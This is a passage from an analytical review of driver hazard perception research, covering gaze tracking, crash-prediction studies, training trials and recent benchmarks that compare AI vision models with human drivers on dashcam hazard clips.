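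These percentages come from small numbers of drivers. At the parked truck, they represent 2, 6 and 12 drivers out of 21. The two younger groups did not differ significantly in any of the six situations taken alone. The better evidence is that novices did worst and the oldest drivers best in 12 of the 14 situations with usable data. The final overall figures were 35.1% for novices, 50.3% for younger experienced drivers and 66.2% for older ones. Pradhan, Fisher and Pollatsek (2005) quote these figures in *The Effects of PC-Based Training on Novice Drivers' Risk Awareness*, a study of training that made novices look at risky areas more often.

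The oldest drivers may have looked most because of their experience, but the 2003 paper suggests that they were making up for poorer eyesight and slower reactions. Despite the extra checking, their rate of fatal crashes was almost the same as that of drivers aged 20 to 25, so a group with a higher gaze score isn't necessarily safer.

A gaze score can give drivers credit for checking whether someone might step out from behind the truck, even if nobody does. A response-time test could not have measured this skill in the same way, because if nobody steps out, there is no hazard to respond to, and a press would count as a false alarm or earn no points. In a prediction test, the right answer would be that nothing happens, so a driver who sensibly expected someone to step out would be marked wrong.

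Gaze can also show whether a driver responded slowly to a hazard because they noticed it late or because they judged it slowly. Malone and Brünken, in *Detection or Appraisal*, cite research in which novices looked at hazards in still pictures as quickly as experts did but took longer to evaluate them. Other studies found that novices were slower to notice hazards. The still pictures may explain the disagreement, since a hazard that is already visible and doesn't move is easier to find than one drivers have to look for while the scene changes.

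### Looking early but acting late

Lee and colleagues' simulator study shows how weakly looking and acting can be linked. Participants drove through a town at 30 mph, in daylight and after dark. In half the drives, they controlled the car themselves. In the other half, an automated system handled steering and speed, and they had to watch the road and take over when necessary. The researchers told them that the system could not detect hazards.

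With the system on, drivers looked at hazards about as early as they did when driving themselves. They looked half a second earlier in one of the six types of event, in which a pedestrian approached from the left but stopped at the kerb. But when a pedestrian did cross or an oncoming car turned across their path, they started braking or steering between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds later than when driving themselves. For a pedestrian crossing from the left, drivers in control of the car responded on average 0.58 seconds before the event became a hazard, while drivers with the system on responded 0.39 seconds after it did. At 30 mph, a car travels about 13 metres in the 0.97 seconds between those responses.

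Part of the delay may come from the instruction to keep the system on as much as possible. Participants may have seen the pedestrian in good time and waited to see whether they had to intervene. Whatever the reason, someone who looked only at the gaze data would have concluded that automation made almost no difference.

Darkness had a smaller effect. After dark, drivers took 2.16 seconds to look at the pedestrian who stopped at the left kerb, compared with 1.52 seconds in daylight. They looked at oncoming cars and at pedestrians from the right about as early after dark as in daylight, perhaps because the cars had their indicators on and those pedestrians walked faster.

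### Looking without seeing

A fixation shows where the eyes were pointing, but people can look straight at something and not notice it. According to Robbins and Chapman, British police recorded "failed to look properly" as a factor in 39% of crashes in 2017, but an officer who arrives afterwards can't easily tell whether a driver never looked or looked and didn't notice.

The University of Nottingham's *Current Research* describes simulator studies suggesting that many crashes in which a car pulls out in front of a motorcycle happen even after the driver has looked directly at the motorcycle. The researchers call these "Saw but Forgot" errors because they think the driver forgets the motorcycle before pulling out. A motorcyclist therefore can't be sure that a driver who has looked at them will wait.

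The problem also occurs outside driving. *Discrepancy Between Gaze Fixation and Risk Perception in Fall Risk Scenarios* compared how well healthcare professionals and students spotted what might make a patient fall. The two groups looked at the risks for similar lengths of time, but the students more often failed to recognise them as dangerous. Similarly, a beginner at the side road could look at the turned head for as long as an expert does without realising what it means.

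Gaze data can also miss things that people do see. Vision away from the point of fixation is less detailed, but it picks up movement and helps guide where people look next. An experienced driver may notice the waiting car start to roll without looking directly at it. Huestegge studied how well people process traffic hazards at different distances from where they are looking. Unlike participants in most laboratory search tasks, they did not know exactly what to look for.

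Pradhan and colleagues considered this objection to their method. They argue that when people attend to something in the corner of their eye, their next fixation usually lands on or near it, so a driver who never looks at a critical area has probably not attended to it. This argument seems reasonable for the hidden area in front of the truck, where nothing was moving to draw attention. It is less convincing for a large moving vehicle, which a driver may respond to before looking at it. Robbins and Chapman cite a 2002 study in which both novices and experienced drivers noticed fewer targets in their peripheral vision when they were looking at a hazard.

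These problems make gaze alone a poor basis for ranking drivers. Moran and colleagues found that location measures separated groups of road users less consistently than response times did. Their main example was asking people to locate a hazard, so the finding may not apply to how early someone looks at a precursor, but the mixed results on horizontal spread are also a reason for caution. Gaze is more useful alongside another measure. If a driver responds late to the car at the side road, the recording can show whether the driver looked at it in time. If so, the driver may need help judging what the turned head means, and practice at scanning the road more widely would probably help little.

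## Checking whether better scores and training mean fewer crashes

Button presses, predictions and gaze recordings are useful to a licensing authority only if they are related to crashes. TRL based its case for the British test on studies that had linked poor hazard perception to a higher accident risk, and on others that had found that training improves the skill. It concluded that training new drivers on a wide scale should reduce their accidents, particularly in the first two or three years.

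That conclusion doesn't follow from the two findings, though it is plausible. Cautious people might press early in a test and also crash less because they drive slowly. Teaching a reckless driver to press earlier would then raise his score without making him safer. Testing drivers and recording their later crashes can therefore show whether scores predict who will crash, but not whether raising the skill prevents crashes. To find that out, researchers have to train some drivers and not others, preferably at random.

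Whether high scorers crash less often also affects how useful human scores are as a benchmark for AI systems. If high scorers crashed as often as low scorers, matching their scores would be very little evidence that an AI system was safe.

### Scores and later crashes

The largest difference comes from a 2011 New South Wales study by Boufous and colleagues, summarised by Raftery and Wundersitz. It covered 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24 who had held a provisional licence for a year or less. The researchers combined a questionnaire with official records of test attempts and police-reported crashes. After adjusting for the drivers' backgrounds, behaviour and how they had learned to drive, they found that those who had failed the hazard perception test at least twice had 1.83 times the crash risk of those who passed first time (95% interval 1.27 to 2.63). The risk was 2.5 times as high among men,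 but there was no increase among women. Drivers from remote areas who had failed twice had 5.5 times the risk, though that estimate is very imprecise (interval 1.6 to 18.7).

Failing the hazard perception test once was not clearly linked to a higher crash risk. Raftery and Wundersitz suggest that people who fail repeatedly may differ in other ways, such as how well they understand English or how willing they are to take risks. This is more likely given that, in the same study, drivers who had failed the practical driving test at least four times had 1.79 times the crash risk of those who passed first time, almost the same increase as for repeated hazard perception failures. Some of the link may therefore be due more to other traits of people who keep failing driving tests than to hazard perception.

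*Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* (Horswill, Hill and Wetton, 2015) compared Queensland drivers' test scores with the crashes they reported. It counted only "active" crashes, in which the driver's vehicle was moving but not parking or reversing. Drivers who failed the test were 25% more likely than those who passed to have an active crash in the following year (interval 6% to 48%), after adjusting for age, sex and how much they drove. They were also 17% more likely to have had one between getting their provisional licence and taking the test.

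"Failing" here means missing a pass mark that the researchers chose because it best separated drivers who crashed from drivers who didn't. A mark chosen to fit one set of crashes will usually do a little worse on the next set. But the link between scores and crashes doesn't depend entirely on that choice. According to Raftery and Wundersitz, each extra second that drivers took to respond was associated with 21% more crashes in the year after the test.

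### What a 25% difference means

Suppose 8 in every 100 drivers who pass the test crash within a year. If those who fail are 25% more likely to crash, 10 in every 100 of them will (8 × 1.25). The interval of 6% to 48% would put the true figure between 8.5 and 11.8 in every 100.

This difference matters across a whole population. If 100,000 people take the test and 20,000 fail, 2,000 of those who fail will crash each year, compared with 1,600 if they crashed at the same rate as those who passed. Removing the difference would spare 400 people a crash each year.

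The test result is a poor guide to whether a particular driver will crash. In the example, 90 of every 100 drivers who fail get through the year without a crash. Even if failing meant 1.83 times the risk, as in New South Wales, about 85 of every 100 would still avoid one. Most of the drivers who crash in the example, 6,400 of 8,400, had passed the test.

### Smaller and missing links

The British evidence comes from the Department for Transport's *Cohort II*, a six-year study that started with 42,851 learners. More than 10,000 of them answered questions about their driving six months after passing the practical test, and just under 2,000 did so after three years. Britain introduced its hazard perception test during the study, so the researchers could compare drivers by score and also compare those who had to take the test with those who qualified before it existed. *How can we produce safer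 new drivers?* (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010) reprints both results from the 2008 report by Wells and colleagues, which Grayson co-wrote. The figures leave out low-speed accidents.

| Comparison | Fewer accidents on public roads | Fewer accidents for which the driver accepted some blame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest scorers (63 points or more) against lowest (41) | 9.4% (at least 0.9%) | 15.6% (at least 4.5%) |
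| Drivers who had to take the test against those who didn't | 11.3% (at least 0.3%) | 17.4% (at least 3%) |

The figures in brackets are lower bounds, which the true values should exceed with 95% confidence. Raftery and Wundersitz give the effects as 3% and 4.5%, which match the lower bounds in the right-hand column. Their review therefore makes the British results look smaller than they were.

The results are still fragile. Each bound is one-sided, and the usual two-sided interval would be wider. A rough conversion puts its lower end at or slightly below zero for three of the four estimates, and at about 2% for the 15.6% estimate. The drivers also reported their own accidents, and only about half of those who received the six-month questionnaire returned it.

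The top row probably understates how well the test could predict accidents, because it covers only people who had passed. Those with the poorest hazard perception were still trying to pass, or had improved before they got a licence. An effective test therefore removes some of the differences in hazard perception that researchers need to show that scores predict accidents.

There is less evidence linking prediction tests to crashes. In Horswill's 2020 study, drivers who reported no recent crashes listed more possible hazards than those who reported crashing. *Further down the road* (Horswill, Hill and colleagues, 2023) reports that the link appeared in two separate samples. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, notes that these crashes were self-reported too. Crashing before the test might also have changed how drivers answered, so a study that recorded crashes after the test would be more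 convincing.

One large study found no link between test scores and crashes. In *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training Program* (2016), Thomas, Rilea and colleagues gave more than 5,000 newly licensed Californians a test based on photographs of nine situations. The drivers clicked where they would look, and the researchers then checked state records for crashes over the next 12 months. The correlation between score and crashes was 0.001, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

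The Californian result is weaker evidence than it seems, because correlations with rare events are always tiny. In the example above, where failing raises the risk by 25%, the correlation between failing and crashing is only about 0.03. With 5,000 drivers, chance can move a correlation by nearly that much in either direction. So the result makes a link as strong as Queensland's unlikely for this test, but doesn't quite rule it out.

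The test itself was also doubtful. Its designers included it to check that people were paying attention to a training programme, and nobody had shown that it measured hazard perception. On average, drivers found only two of the nine hazards. Young men scored higher than young women, although untrained men went on to have more crashes than untrained women. Thomas and colleagues point out that experienced drivers often do no better than novices on tests that ask people to click on pictures, even when eye tracking shows that they recognise hazards better on the road. The Californian result is a good reason to check each test against crashes separately, since tests with similar names may measure different things.

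### Whether raising the skill prevents crashes

The bottom row of the British table is the most encouraging evidence that a licensing test prevents crashes. Drivers who had to take the test had 11.3% fewer accidents in their first year than drivers who qualified without it, and 17.4% fewer accidents for which they admitted some blame. The comparison adjusts for age, sex, experience and amount of driving. But it compares earlier drivers with later ones, so anything else that changed in those years could have contributed. The Department for Transport warns that associations in the study are not necessarily causal. In their 2010 review, Helman and colleagues call the result a major success story, which seems too strong for an estimate whose lower bound is 0.3%.

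The Californian study avoided most of this problem because it was a trial that assigned training. It used Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT), a computer programme from Donald Fisher's group, which had earlier tested whether drivers look at places that could hide a hazard. In a small study on real roads, people who had taken RAPT looked at the hazards 64.4% of the time, compared with 37.3% for untrained drivers. The Californian trial tested whether the training also reduced crashes.

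Staff at six licensing offices recruited 5,251 people aged 16 to 18 who had just passed their driving test. Each office gave the full programme one week and only the first test the next, so the assignment was nearly random. Trainees saw an overhead plan of each situation, then photographs from the driver's seat, and clicked where they would look. If they missed the hazard twice, the programme marked it in red and explained it. The training itself took about eight minutes.

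Over the following year, trained drivers had 8.2 recorded crashes per 100 drivers, and untrained drivers had 8.9. The difference could easily be chance. With 439 crashes in total, a rough 95% interval for the effect of training runs from 24% fewer crashes to 11% more. The crash rates per 100 drivers suggest that men and women responded differently.

| | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Men aged 16 | 8.0 | 9.6 |
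| Men aged 17 | 12.9 | 7.4 |
| Men aged 18 | 11.6 | 7.5 |
| Women aged 16 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Women aged 17 | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Women aged 18 | 8.3 | 10.0 |

Trained men had 23.7% fewer crashes than untrained men (p = 0.019). Trained women had 10.7% more crashes than untrained women, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.46). Thomas and colleagues suggest that men had more to gain because they drive more and faster, or that women benefit less from computer-based training.

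The researchers had planned to compare the sexes rather than searching for any group with a good result, but the evidence is still weak. The difference between the sexes was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.047) and not significant in another (p = 0.058). Earlier studies of hazard perception training had found no such difference, and 16-year-old men did slightly worse with training. The training also didn't affect how long drivers went before their first crash. The result justifies another trial with more young men, but an authority shouldn't yet plan on a 24% reduction.

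Roberts and colleagues (2021) looked at RAPT and income. Their study is almost certainly a reanalysis of the Californian trial, although Raftery and Wundersitz present it as separate. The details match closely, including the nine scenarios and eight minutes of training. Overall, crashes rose by 3% for each percentage-point rise in the poverty rate, but among trained drivers they fell by 5% for each point. Trained drivers had fewer crashes than untrained ones where the poverty rate was above 30%, and there was no difference where it was below 5%.

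Raftery and Wundersitz object that the analysis did not account for how much people drove, and that poorer teenagers may have had less chance to drive. This is a fair criticism of the link between poverty and crashes, but less of a problem for the comparison between trained and untrained drivers, because limited access to a car should affect both groups about equally. The size of the effect is more troubling. If the two groups crash equally often at a poverty rate of 5%, these percentages imply that at 30% trained drivers would crash less than a third as often as untrained ones. Eight minutes of training is unlikely to do that much. The finding may mean that some people benefit more than others, but the numbers look unstable.

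*Driver2020* (Weekley, Helman and colleagues, 2024), a British trial, tested training as learners might meet it in practice. It randomly assigned learners aged 17 to 24 to groups. One group could take three online hazard perception modules, but nobody had to complete them, and the researchers deliberately offered no strong incentive. In the first year after the driving test, the 769 people in that group with survey data reported about as many collisions as the 925 in the control group.

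This result shows what a government can expect from making a course available, which was the trial's purpose. It can't show much about the course itself, because few people took it. The control group also had some training, since British learners have to pass a hazard perception test anyway. Helman and colleagues' 2025 study of the computer-generated clips cites a finding that 96% of candidates used practice materials to prepare. The trial therefore compared extra training with the ordinary amount.

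The longest follow-up comes from the Netherlands. Kuipers, Mulder and Voskes (2026), in *Training for the unexpected*, used records and questionnaires from 2,372 people who had learned partly on a driving simulator between 2008 and 2023. Some had about four hours of hazard training, which included virtual crashes so that they could learn from their mistakes. The others had used simulators without this training. Trained learners looked around better at simulated junctions, needed fewer lessons on the road and were more likely to pass their driving exam first time. But after they got their licences, they reported about as many violations, errors and accidents as the others.

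Assignment was not random here, and the groups differed slightly in sex, education and fear of driving. But the lead author works for the company that makes the simulators, and the company had hoped to find safer driving, so bias in the company's favour is unlikely to explain the lack of an effect.

There is better evidence that training changes how people drive. Raftery and Wundersitz describe a randomised trial by Horswill and colleagues (2022) of an online course with six weekly half-hour sessions. Trainees predicted what would happen in traffic clips, analysed real crashes, listened to an expert's commentary and practised in their own cars. Dashcams with motion sensors recorded their driving for a month before the course and two months after. Compared with an untrained group, the trainees braked hard less often, spent less time speeding and went over the limit by less when they sped.

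We would expect drivers who see trouble coming earlier to brake hard less often. Botzer and colleagues, who followed 33 students for six weeks, also found that those with worse hazard perception scores braked hard more often. But hard braking is an ambiguous measure, because it is sometimes the right response to a hazard and because driving more slowly also reduces the need for it. The course used crash footage to persuade trainees that they were at risk, so it may have made them more cautious as well as more skilled. A road authority would welcome either change, but only greater skill would confirm the theory behind the training.

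### Why a real effect could be missed

Most training studies don't measure crashes. NHTSA describes a 2015 review in which McDonald and colleagues examined 19 studies of drivers under 21. Training improved hazard perception in all 19, but none measured crashes. Kuipers and colleagues cite later reviews, including one by Prabhakharan and colleagues (2024), that also found improvements immediately after training.

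The main obstacle is that crashes are rare, even among new drivers. If untrained drivers have r crashes each per year and trained drivers have s, the number of drivers needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × (r + s) ÷ (r − s)²

The constant 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table's baseline is 0.089 crashes a year, the rate for untrained drivers in California.

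| Real reduction in crashes | Drivers needed in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | about 2,500 |
| 10% | about 17,000 |
| 5% | about 69,000 |

The Californian trial had about 2,600 drivers in each group, which was probably enough to detect a reduction in crashes of a quarter but most likely too few to detect a reduction of a tenth. Thomas and colleagues describe their sample of over 5,000 as just adequate. Splitting the drivers by sex halved the group sizes again, and statistically significant results from small groups tend to overestimate the effect.

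Low take-up makes a fall in crashes even harder to detect. Suppose a quarter of the people offered a course complete it, and it prevents a fifth of their crashes. The whole group will then have only 5% fewer crashes. At the Californian crash rate, a trial would need about 69,000 people in each group to detect that difference, and *Driver2020* had fewer than a thousand.

Many crashes also have little to do with the driver's hazard perception. Raftery and Wundersitz give the example of a driver who is hit from behind. Other drivers skid on a slippery road, or drive while drunk or tired. Some see the hazard in time but choose the wrong response, or swerve to avoid one collision and cause another. If better anticipation could avoid half of all crashes, and training prevents 20% of that half, the total falls by only 10%. The British results fit this explanation, because both estimates were larger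 for accidents in which the driver accepted some blame.

Researchers can deal with this by narrowing the definition of a crash, as Horswill did in Queensland by leaving out parking and reversing. This leaves fewer crashes to count, and it can introduce bias when drivers judge their own blame, because drivers who have learned to look for hazards may be more willing to admit that they missed one.

Both sources of crash data are incomplete, because police records leave out many minor collisions and drivers may forget or hide their crashes. Nobody records the crashes that drivers avoid, even though the training is meant to prevent crashes.

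Most of new drivers' extra risk comes very early. In the 2010 review, Helman and colleagues describe an American study in which 911 high-school students reported their collisions. The students had 3.2 collisions per 10,000 miles over their first 250 miles of solo driving, and only about 0.7 by the time they had driven 1,000 miles. Someone who drives 7,500 miles a year reaches 1,000 miles in about seven weeks. Training has to work during those weeks to prevent many crashes. A study that averages over a year or more could understate a short-lived benefit.

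The benefits of some courses fade even sooner. In a 2013 experiment by Wetton and colleagues, novices improved after practising either expert commentary or prediction, but a week later neither exercise on its own had a significant effect. A 2023 study by Horswill and colleagues tested a course designed to have longer-lasting effects, apparently the same one used in the dashcam trial. It mixed several kinds of exercise over six sessions at least a week apart. Trained novices made better predictions than untrained ones about nine days after the course, and their advantage had not significantly shrunk after about ten weeks.

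Training can also backfire if it makes people overconfident. Horswill and colleagues note that many earlier driver training courses, not necessarily about hazards, were associated with more crashes afterwards, possibly because people who think they have improved take more risks. Trained drivers in the 2023 study did not rate their own skill more highly than before, which is reassuring, but the study did not measure crashes.

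### Learning the test without the skill

A course can raise test scores without making drivers safer on the road. The Californian drivers found 1.98 of the nine hazards before eight minutes of training and 6.77 afterwards. But both tests and the training used the same nine situations, and Thomas and colleagues concede that the later scores might measure only whether people remembered where to click. Neither the later scores nor the amount of improvement was significantly related to crashes.

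The Dutch study shows a similar pattern over a longer period, with better exam results but no fewer accidents. In *Driver2020*, learners who completed at least one hazard perception module needed an average of 1.19 attempts to pass the theory test, which includes the hazard perception clips, compared with 1.37 for the control group. This difference may reflect real skill, better exam technique or the kind of person who completes an optional course. The researchers tried to correct for the last possibility, but they could only adjust for differences that had been measured.

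Psychologists have long known that skills learned in one setting often fail to carry over to another. Helman and colleagues apply this to driving in the 2010 review. A learner usually drives with an instructor, on familiar roads and well rested. A few months later the same person may be driving friends home late at night on unfamiliar roads. Someone who always spots the waiting car at the side road on a screen can still miss it when driving and talking to a passenger. Clips filmed from the driver's seat at least look like the real task, which is one reason Helman and colleagues expect more from hazard perception training than from traditional driver education.

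Raftery and Wundersitz conclude that if a training course only teaches people who failed the licensing test how to pass it, those people will start driving alone sooner and be no safer. They stress that this needs more research, since so few studies have looked at crashes.

Widespread practice can also weaken a test's link with crashes. When everyone uses the same practice clips, a high score reflects how long people practised as well as how skilled they are. The British crash results come from the first years of the test, which used filmed clips. Britain has since replaced these with computer-generated clips, and nobody has yet compared scores on the new clips with crashes. Helman and colleagues recommended in 2025 that the licensing agency follow samples of candidates and compare their scores with their later collisions. Because thousands of people take the test, this would be much easier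 than setting up a new trial, and repeating it every few years would show whether the link was weakening.

### How a licensing test could improve safety

A video test takes a few minutes and teaches very little by itself, so if it reduces crashes, it must do so through how people prepare for it. Helman and colleagues assume in the 2010 review that the British test worked by encouraging practice, both with training videos and on the road with instructors. Since almost every candidate prepares, even a modest benefit from practice could add up across the country. An optional course that few people take lacks that advantage, so the disappointing result of *Driver2020* doesn't show that a compulsory test is useless.

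Raftery and Wundersitz think a test probably reduces crashes mainly by delaying solo driving. People who fail have to wait, and learners rarely crash while supervised. A test could therefore be worthwhile even if it didn't improve anyone's skill. Good evidence supports keeping young drivers out of risky situations. A 2009 analysis of US and Canadian licensing systems that restrict new drivers, for example at night or with teenage passengers, found a 19.1% lower death rate among 16-year-old drivers but no overall effect at ages 17 to 19.

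But delay alone can't easily explain the British result, because that study counted accidents in each driver's first year after qualifying, whenever that year began. A candidate who fails the test and passes two months later still has a full first year of driving counted, including the dangerous early weeks. Waiting would lower the accident rate in that year only if candidates used the time to improve, or if being slightly older made them safer.

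In a later analysis of the British data by Sexton and Grayson, new drivers who had practised more in busy town centres before qualifying went longer before their first collision. More driving in the rain with a professional instructor was also associated with a longer time before the first collision. People who choose to practise in difficult conditions may already be more careful, so this doesn't prove that the practice protected them. Still, a candidate who has failed the test would probably benefit more from driving through a crowded high street with a supervisor while waiting to retake it than from watching the same practice clips again.

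## Giving the video tests to AI models

Researchers have given traffic scenes to general-purpose AI models since 2023, and the models have changed so quickly that every result needs a date. In the most recent comparison, from November 2026, six models and three people judged the same dashcam frames. All six models were worse than people at distinguishing the moment just before a hazard began from just after, but the best two came close. Earlier models did much worse, often because they reported hazards almost everywhere.

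The earliest of these studies, *Putting ChatGPT vision (GPT-4V) to the test* (Driessen, Dodou and colleagues, 2024), used photographs. In late 2023, the researchers tested the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepted images, using 210 pictures from a car-mounted camera on German roads. About 650 people had already rated each picture for risk.

GPT-4V's ratings depended on the wording of the request. When the researchers asked how stressed a driver would be, its answers correlated with the human ratings at 0.73, but when they asked about the risk to pedestrians, the correlation was 0.13. They reached 0.83 by averaging over many prompts and adding measurements from an object-detection program. Much of that agreement didn't need GPT-4V, though, because the number of people in the picture, the size of the detected objects and the car's speed gave 0.75 on their own.

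A photograph also can't show whether a waiting car has begun to creep forward. The study found that GPT-4V and people rated roughly the same scenes as risky, but rating a scene's risk is different from predicting what someone in it will do next.

### Hazards almost everywhere

In *Methodology and Benchmark for Automated Driving Theory Test of Large Language Models*, Pei, Wu and colleagues gave both parts of the British theory test to two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o passed the multiple-choice part with 88%, against a pass mark of 86%. For the hazard perception part, they used 54 published clips with official start and end points for each hazard. They split the clips into frames and asked the models whether each frame showed a hazard.

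GPT-4o reported a hazard in 270 of the 272 frames inside the official hazard periods, but also in 1,139 of the 1,223 frames outside them. The signal detection formulas for sensitivity and response bias then give

d′ = 2.44 − 1.49 = 0.95

c = −½(2.44 + 1.49) = −1.96

The table adds results for a third model, Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B from 2025, which other researchers tested on similar clips.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
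| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 93% | 0.95 | −1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 79% | 1.15 | −1.37 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 77% | 47% | 0.83 | −0.33 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B, compressed | 11% | 10% | 0.03 | 1.26 |

GPT-4o could tell the two kinds of frame apart somewhat, but its threshold was so low that this hardly showed in its answers. If better instructions moved the threshold to the midpoint without changing d′, the formulas predict 68% hits and 32% false alarms. For comparison, c was between −0.10 and −0.18 in all four groups of drivers in the Granada study.

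The d′ values are harder to compare with human ones. The 1,495 frames came from only 54 clips, and neighbouring frames look much alike. Every clip also contained a hazard, so some "false alarms" came shortly before the hazard's official start, when a good driver might already have been wary. But that can't explain a false-alarm rate of 93%. In one example, GPT-4o flagged a pedestrian on the pavement because they were near the kerb and might step out. Pei and colleagues suggest that the model lacked training on driving, that its general training had made it too cautious, or that their prompt encouraged caution, but they didn't test any of these explanations.

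Accuracy is a misleading measure here. The counts give an accuracy of 24% for GPT-4o and 35% for GPT-4o-mini (the paper's prose swaps the two figures), but a program that always answered "no hazard" would have scored 82%. The Cosmos results have the same problem. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the model on 224 practice clips for the British test. When they compressed it to run faster, it lost almost all ability to tell hazards from safe driving, yet its accuracy rose from 60% to 69% because it now answered "normal" most of the time and most of the footage was normal. They may also have lowered the scores of both versions by asking whether the scene violated normal driving expectations, since some hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping onto a zebra crossing, are normal.

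Pei and colleagues also converted the answers into points, and the scores depend almost entirely on how much the model's alarm had to overlap an official hazard to count as a match. They measured overlap by dividing the time when both the alarm and the hazard were present by the time when at least one was. For example, a six-second alarm that covers a two-second hazard has an overlap of 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33, which counts as a match if the required overlap is 0.2 but not if it is 0.5. GPT-4o scored 270 out of 270 when the required overlap was 0.2, 135 when it was 0.5 and 35 when it was 0.7.

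Each of these totals equals five points for every matched hazard, so the scores didn't distinguish early from late detection. This is probably because a model that reports hazards nearly all the time is already reporting them when the scoring window opens. In the real test, a candidate who clicked like this would risk getting zero, so the perfect score and the half score are both poor estimates of how GPT-4o would have done under British rules.

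Among later models, too, those that missed fewer accidents tended to give more false alarms. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, June 2026) tested 13 models from the Qwen, Gemma, Gemini, Claude and GPT families on 481 videos with an accident and 259 without. The models received each video a few seconds at a time and had to decide whether to warn. On the strictest measure, a model's first warning had to name the right source of danger and come after the danger became visible but at least one second before the accident. No model managed this on more than 20% of the accident videos.

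Models that detected more dangers also raised more false alarms (correlation 0.64), as we would expect if they differed more in how readily they warned than in how well they told danger from safety. The models did better on home videos, where a danger such as a baby climbing the rail of a crib looks unusual, than on driving videos, where the seconds before a crash often look like ordinary traffic. In driving, they warned on safe and dangerous clips alike.

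### Falling behind as the accident approaches

People and models also differ in how they use the last few seconds. In *Mind the Gap*, Ryu and Wallraven (2026) asked 30 drivers and five models from 2025 whether an accident was about to happen. The researchers cut 100 dashcam videos, half of which ended in an accident, into five overlapping two-second segments each. The last segment stopped half a second before the accident, or half a second before the end of the video if there was no accident.

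They measured performance with an F1 score, which combines the share of accidents a viewer predicts with the share of their accident predictions that are right. They averaged this with the equivalent score for the normal videos. A perfect viewer would score 1, and one guessing at random about 0.5. The table shows the scores for people and the two best models.

| Seconds before the end | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
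| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.5 to 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 5.5 to 3.5 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 4.5 to 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 3.5 to 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 2.5 to 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

In the earliest segments, the models scored about 0.55 and people scored 0.46, but the models probably weren't anticipating accidents better, since their scores were barely above guessing. Always answering "no accident" would score only 0.33, so the human score may reflect people's reluctance to predict an accident without evidence. As the accident approached, people improved steeply, while the models hardly changed until the last segment. This fits Song and Wolfe's finding that hazards become much easier to locate in the last two seconds before they begin.

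Memory may have helped the people a little, but it can't easily explain a gap of 0.26 in the last segment. People saw all 500 segments in random order, so someone who had already watched the end of a video could have recognised an earlier part of it. But that would have helped with early segments too, and people did badly on those.

*RiskCueBench* (Luo, Prabhu and colleagues, January 2026) reports a larger gap between people and models. The test mixed short clips from before car crashes with clips of normal driving. People scored 0.98, and the best model in the main results, Google's Gemini 3 Flash from late 2025, scored 0.69. Random guessing would score 0.50. Several features of the test make this gap hard to trust.

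The risky clips lasted 1.38 seconds on average and the normal ones 3.49 seconds. If the lengths follow bell curves with the reported spreads, a viewer could be right about 94% of the time without looking at the picture, by calling every clip shorter than about 2.6 seconds risky. People may have unintentionally noticed the difference in length. Luo and colleagues don't say how they got the human score, so we can't tell whether people saw the full video or the same frames as the models.

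The models received only one frame per second, so they got one or two frames from a typical risky clip. One frame can't show that a car is braking, and it is hard to judge from two. The general procedure for building the benchmark also favoured videos on which a panel of five models disagreed, and at least two of those five were among the models tested. This selection lowers the scores of those models and similar ones, but doesn't necessarily make the clips harder for people. Luo and colleagues skipped some of the filtering steps for the crash videos, but don't make clear whether they skipped this one.

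People probably did better than these models, since Ryu and Wallraven, using segments of equal length, also found a large gap near the accident. The size of the gap in RiskCueBench is much less certain.

### The newest models and people on the same frames

*Same Clip, Different Moment* (November 2026) avoids most of these problems. It compares six recent models with three people who answered the same questions about the same frames. Both said whether they would give a warning at that moment and rated the risk on a five-level scale. Each judgement covered five seconds of video, shown as 31 frames. The models judged 925 real clips, and the people judged moments from 180 of those clips, including 30 with no hazard.

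The main measure compares a viewer's risk rating one second before the labelled onset of a hazard with their rating half a second after it. A clip scores 1 if the later rating is higher, 0.5 if the two are equal and 0 if it is lower. The average over all clips, called the onset AUC, is 0.5 for a viewer whose ratings don't respond to the hazard. People gave a warning in 25% of hazard clips one second before onset and in 84% half a second before the accident. The models' AUC values below are the human average minus the reported differences.

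| Viewer | Onset AUC | How its warnings differed from people's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, average of three | 0.73 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.67 | Fewer just before the accident |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.67 | Fewer just before the accident |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.59 | More before onset (57%) |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 0.59 | Fewer just before the accident (59%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.55 | More before onset (47%) |
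| Nemotron-3.5-Super-VL | 0.55 | Far fewer just before the accident (19%) |

The best two models did about as well as the weakest of the three people, whose AUC was 0.68. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference of less than 0.10 from the human average as equivalent, and GPT-6 Astra narrowly met that standard. Averaging the three people's ratings removed some individual errors and gave an AUC of 0.82. Every model was at least 0.15 below that.

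In 2024, GPT-4o called nearly everything a hazard. Some of the 2026 models also warn too early, but others give no warning when a collision is half a second away. Telling all of them to be less cautious would make this second group worse.

The study also casts doubt on the labels that other tests use. Most of the people warned before the labelled onset on 29% of the 120 clips from one collection. Some of those warnings would have come even without a danger, since most people also warned early on 10% of the safe clips, but the difference is too large to be chance. In PaSBench-Video, annotators who were unsure when a danger became visible chose the later moment, so some of the warnings that counted as too early may have been good anticipation. The official windows in the British clips could also treat a model's good anticipation as too early, as they do for a very observant candidate.

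Three people are too few to represent drivers in general, and they had an easier task than a driver does because they could pause the video, replay it and study single frames. The result still covers newer models than any other study here, and it is the best available evidence of how models compare with people on this kind of test.

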